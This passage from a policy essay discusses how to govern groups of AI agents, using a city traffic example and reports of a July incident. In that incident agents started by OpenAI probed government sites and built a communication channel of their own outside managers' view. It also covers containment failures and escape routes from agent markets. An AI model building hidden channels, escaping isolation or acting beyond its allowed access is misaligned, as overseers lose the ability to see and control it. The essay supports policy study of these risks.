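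With several owners, someone also has to decide who sends the signal. If every owner's consent is necessary, any of them can shut down a competitor's member by withholding it. If one owner's consent is enough, the navigation firm can keep its own agent running even if everyone else objects. The owners might let the city withdraw a permit for an hour and require agreement for any longer withdrawal.

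Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Automatic monitors would respond to warning signs, such as a jump in messages between agents, first by raising fees or limiting particular agents, and in the worst case by pausing everything that is not essential. A graded response is attractive because stopping the whole system is so disruptive that operators hesitate to do it. But setting the thresholds requires data from normal operation, and if a group's members change every night, its normal behaviour may not last long enough to provide that data.

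### Responsibility

The law works fairly well when an AI system has one owner. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, the tribunal rejected what it saw as an attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

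Suppose Tuesday's jam delays an ambulance and the patient suffers lasting harm. The controller gave more green time to the busier road, as the city intended, the navigation agent passed its tests, and the bus scheduler requested only the priority it was entitled to. Fortunato argues that liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and cannot handle causes spread over thousands of interactions.

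Courts can still assign liability when several parties contribute to the same harm. Several drivers can share the blame for one pile-up, and many legal systems let the victim recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who then divide it among themselves. But the victim usually has to show that somebody did something wrong. The navigation firm might be at fault for changing how its agent reacts without telling the city, but only if it had a duty to tell the city.

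Artzt and deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow from the decision to let an agent act without human review, and that parties that work together should explicitly allocate responsibility in advance instead of leaving courts to reconstruct it. The three owners could agree, for instance, that an owner that changes its system pays for any resulting damage unless it first tested the change against the others' current versions. This would give the navigation firm a reason to test with lights that react. The agreement would not bind the patient, who did not sign it and can still sue any of the owners.

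Tomašev and colleagues also propose a bond. Before an agent takes on a high-consequence task, it deposits money, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. The money goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Bonds guarantee that there is money to collect, but they favour large owners. They also might not help in cases like the traffic example, where no one was clearly negligent.

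Some agents may have no owner to sue. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) presents a scheme by the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock and colleagues, based on animal law. If a Pomeranian bites someone, its owner can be taken to court, but a wolf has no owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* lists all the categories.

| | Low risk | High risk |
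|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients come first |
| No accountable owner | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and modified | Wolf: a dangerous system beyond human control |

Medieval communities tolerated foxes but killed wolves. Similarly, the scheme replaces compensation with removal for the most dangerous ownerless agents, but these agents are difficult to stop. The scheme also classifies systems one at a time. Joseph warns that many agents that each pose little risk may cause harm because they become dangerous only together, and the table doesn't cover such groups.

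The law could instead treat the group as a legal entity, as it treats a company. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, explore this idea with the philosopher Christian List, who has argued that collectives such as corporations can be goal-directed agents. But unlike a company, a group of AI agents has no assets, address or directors unless people provide them. Owners might welcome a legal entity that has none of these but takes the blame, as Air Canada tried to make its chatbot do.

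Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. The three owners could name an arbiter for this purpose. The city is a natural candidate because it controls the roads, but it has a stake in disputes about its own lights.

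People need to report incidents so that others can learn from them. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines as those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI finds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the attack on Hugging Face could plausibly qualify only as harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for AI models.

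The traffic jam doesn't fit either, because it is serious but clears by noon, so it is not irreversible. The harm to the patient would count if somebody connected it to the traffic lights. Without the ambulance, there might be nothing to report, and the next city would get no warning.

If a duty falls only on the owner, the owner may also fulfil it too late. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed its own agents' suspicious activity. Victims therefore need somewhere to report harm from an unknown source, and someone has to match their reports with the owners' records. Investigators can also use good records to rule out AI as a cause. When several large American organisations had outages in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence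 was responsible. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

### Responses to the July incident

OpenAI's most visible changes were to its own training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that it paused the reinforcement learning of models meant for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that in September the company announced a much wider pause, covering training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models. A single owner can take strong measures like these, but the wider pause suggests that the first did not solve the problem.

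OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents before LawAI co-hosted a policy event on 24 August. Governments have mostly responded with non-binding agreements. On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Axios reported in September that the United States had also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. The European Omnibus had already postponed the deadline for high-risk systems.

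Rules for groups of agents are at an earlier stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) announces proposed principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent systems. The proposals draw on experience with financial markets, self-driving vehicles and the law.

Not everyone thinks the incident calls for new kinds of rules. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about technology, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping and more readily available. Much of what went wrong in July supports this. Removing the impossible tasks from the test and properly isolating the service would have prevented most of it, and neither step requires a theory of swarms. But these are repairs by one owner to its own test, and they offer less guidance for a city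 where every owner's system works as intended.

### Bans, markets and better models

Proposals for dealing with such groups differ in where they would intervene. The simplest is a ban. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposal covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The best argument for it is that it acts while there is still only one agent, so the membership stays countable and nobody has to predict how a population will behave.

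The ban's strength depends on what counts as approval. The navigation firm could comply by having an employee press a button every night, which would add very little safety. If approval had to meet Artzt and deVadoss's standard, the ban would be much stronger and nightly updates would probably end. The ban also wouldn't stop people who ignore it, and anyone can run a downloadable model. It would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI itself started the agents. It makes more sense as protection against lineages that outlive their operators than as a general rule for groups.

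Tomašev and colleagues place the main controls in the market where agents trade. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, in which case tests of individual models would never detect it. Their best argument is that an agent's transactions can be visible even though its reasoning is opaque. A group of agents may then be easier to govern than one very capable system, because people can set prices, limits and access rules for the exchanges between them.

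This works only if the exchanges take place where the managers can see them, and the July agents built a channel of their own. The designers also face what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. A market is useful because it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is a possible way out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests deciding sector by sector, with sealed test markets for higher-risk uses and more open ones elsewhere, and warns that agent markets may also arise without anyone designing them. Safer agents may lose customers, too, since checks take time and computing. Tomašev and colleagues would reward these agents with certificates that let them charge more, though they admit that risks are often hard to estimate beforehand. Their layers of defence are robust only if the layers do not fail together, which is a lot to assume if the agents, judges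 and monitors all run on similar models.

They draw on multi-agent risk research, which sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents may fail to coordinate although they want the same thing, they may come into conflict, or they may collude when people need them to compete. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. A shared channel would help the city's controller and the navigation agent to coordinate, but it would also help two pricing agents to fix prices. A manager cannot use the classification to judge how likely each failure is, and some failures are hard to classify. The agents in the July group, for example, coordinated well on something that nobody wanted from them.

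Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use an analogy from fishing to argue for making the shared environment safe. A hundred boats hear that whales are near, and 90 turn back. The ten that carry on return with full holds, so fewer captains will turn back next time. Good behaviour is unstable if the environment rewards bad behaviour, and no real environment will contain only well-behaved agents. Law and reputation restrain people to some extent, but agents have no equivalent yet.

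An obvious objection is that shaping incentives requires authority over the environment, which federated and open arrangements lack. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential and that an environment with more of them is probably safer. Their disagreement with people who would start with the models is therefore mostly about where to direct additional effort.

The case for starting with the models is that rules and guardrails cover only situations somebody foresaw. In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026) argue that controls added after deployment do not guide an agent in unfamiliar settings, whereas the agent carries values learned in training into any setting. They propose human rights law as a source of training signals. Their evidence is preliminary. Two small models graded 100 simulated failures using either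 a human rights framework or a list of rules from governments and companies, but the study did not test an agent trained on those grades.

The July incident gives this view some support, since a main model with a different training history might never have started the board. But better alignment with each owner would not help in the traffic example, since all three systems already did what their owners wanted. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues want agents to take account of society at large and not only their users. A navigation agent with that aim would consider the passengers stuck on the side streets. But it would still need to know how strongly the lights react to avoid the jam, and only the city can provide that information.
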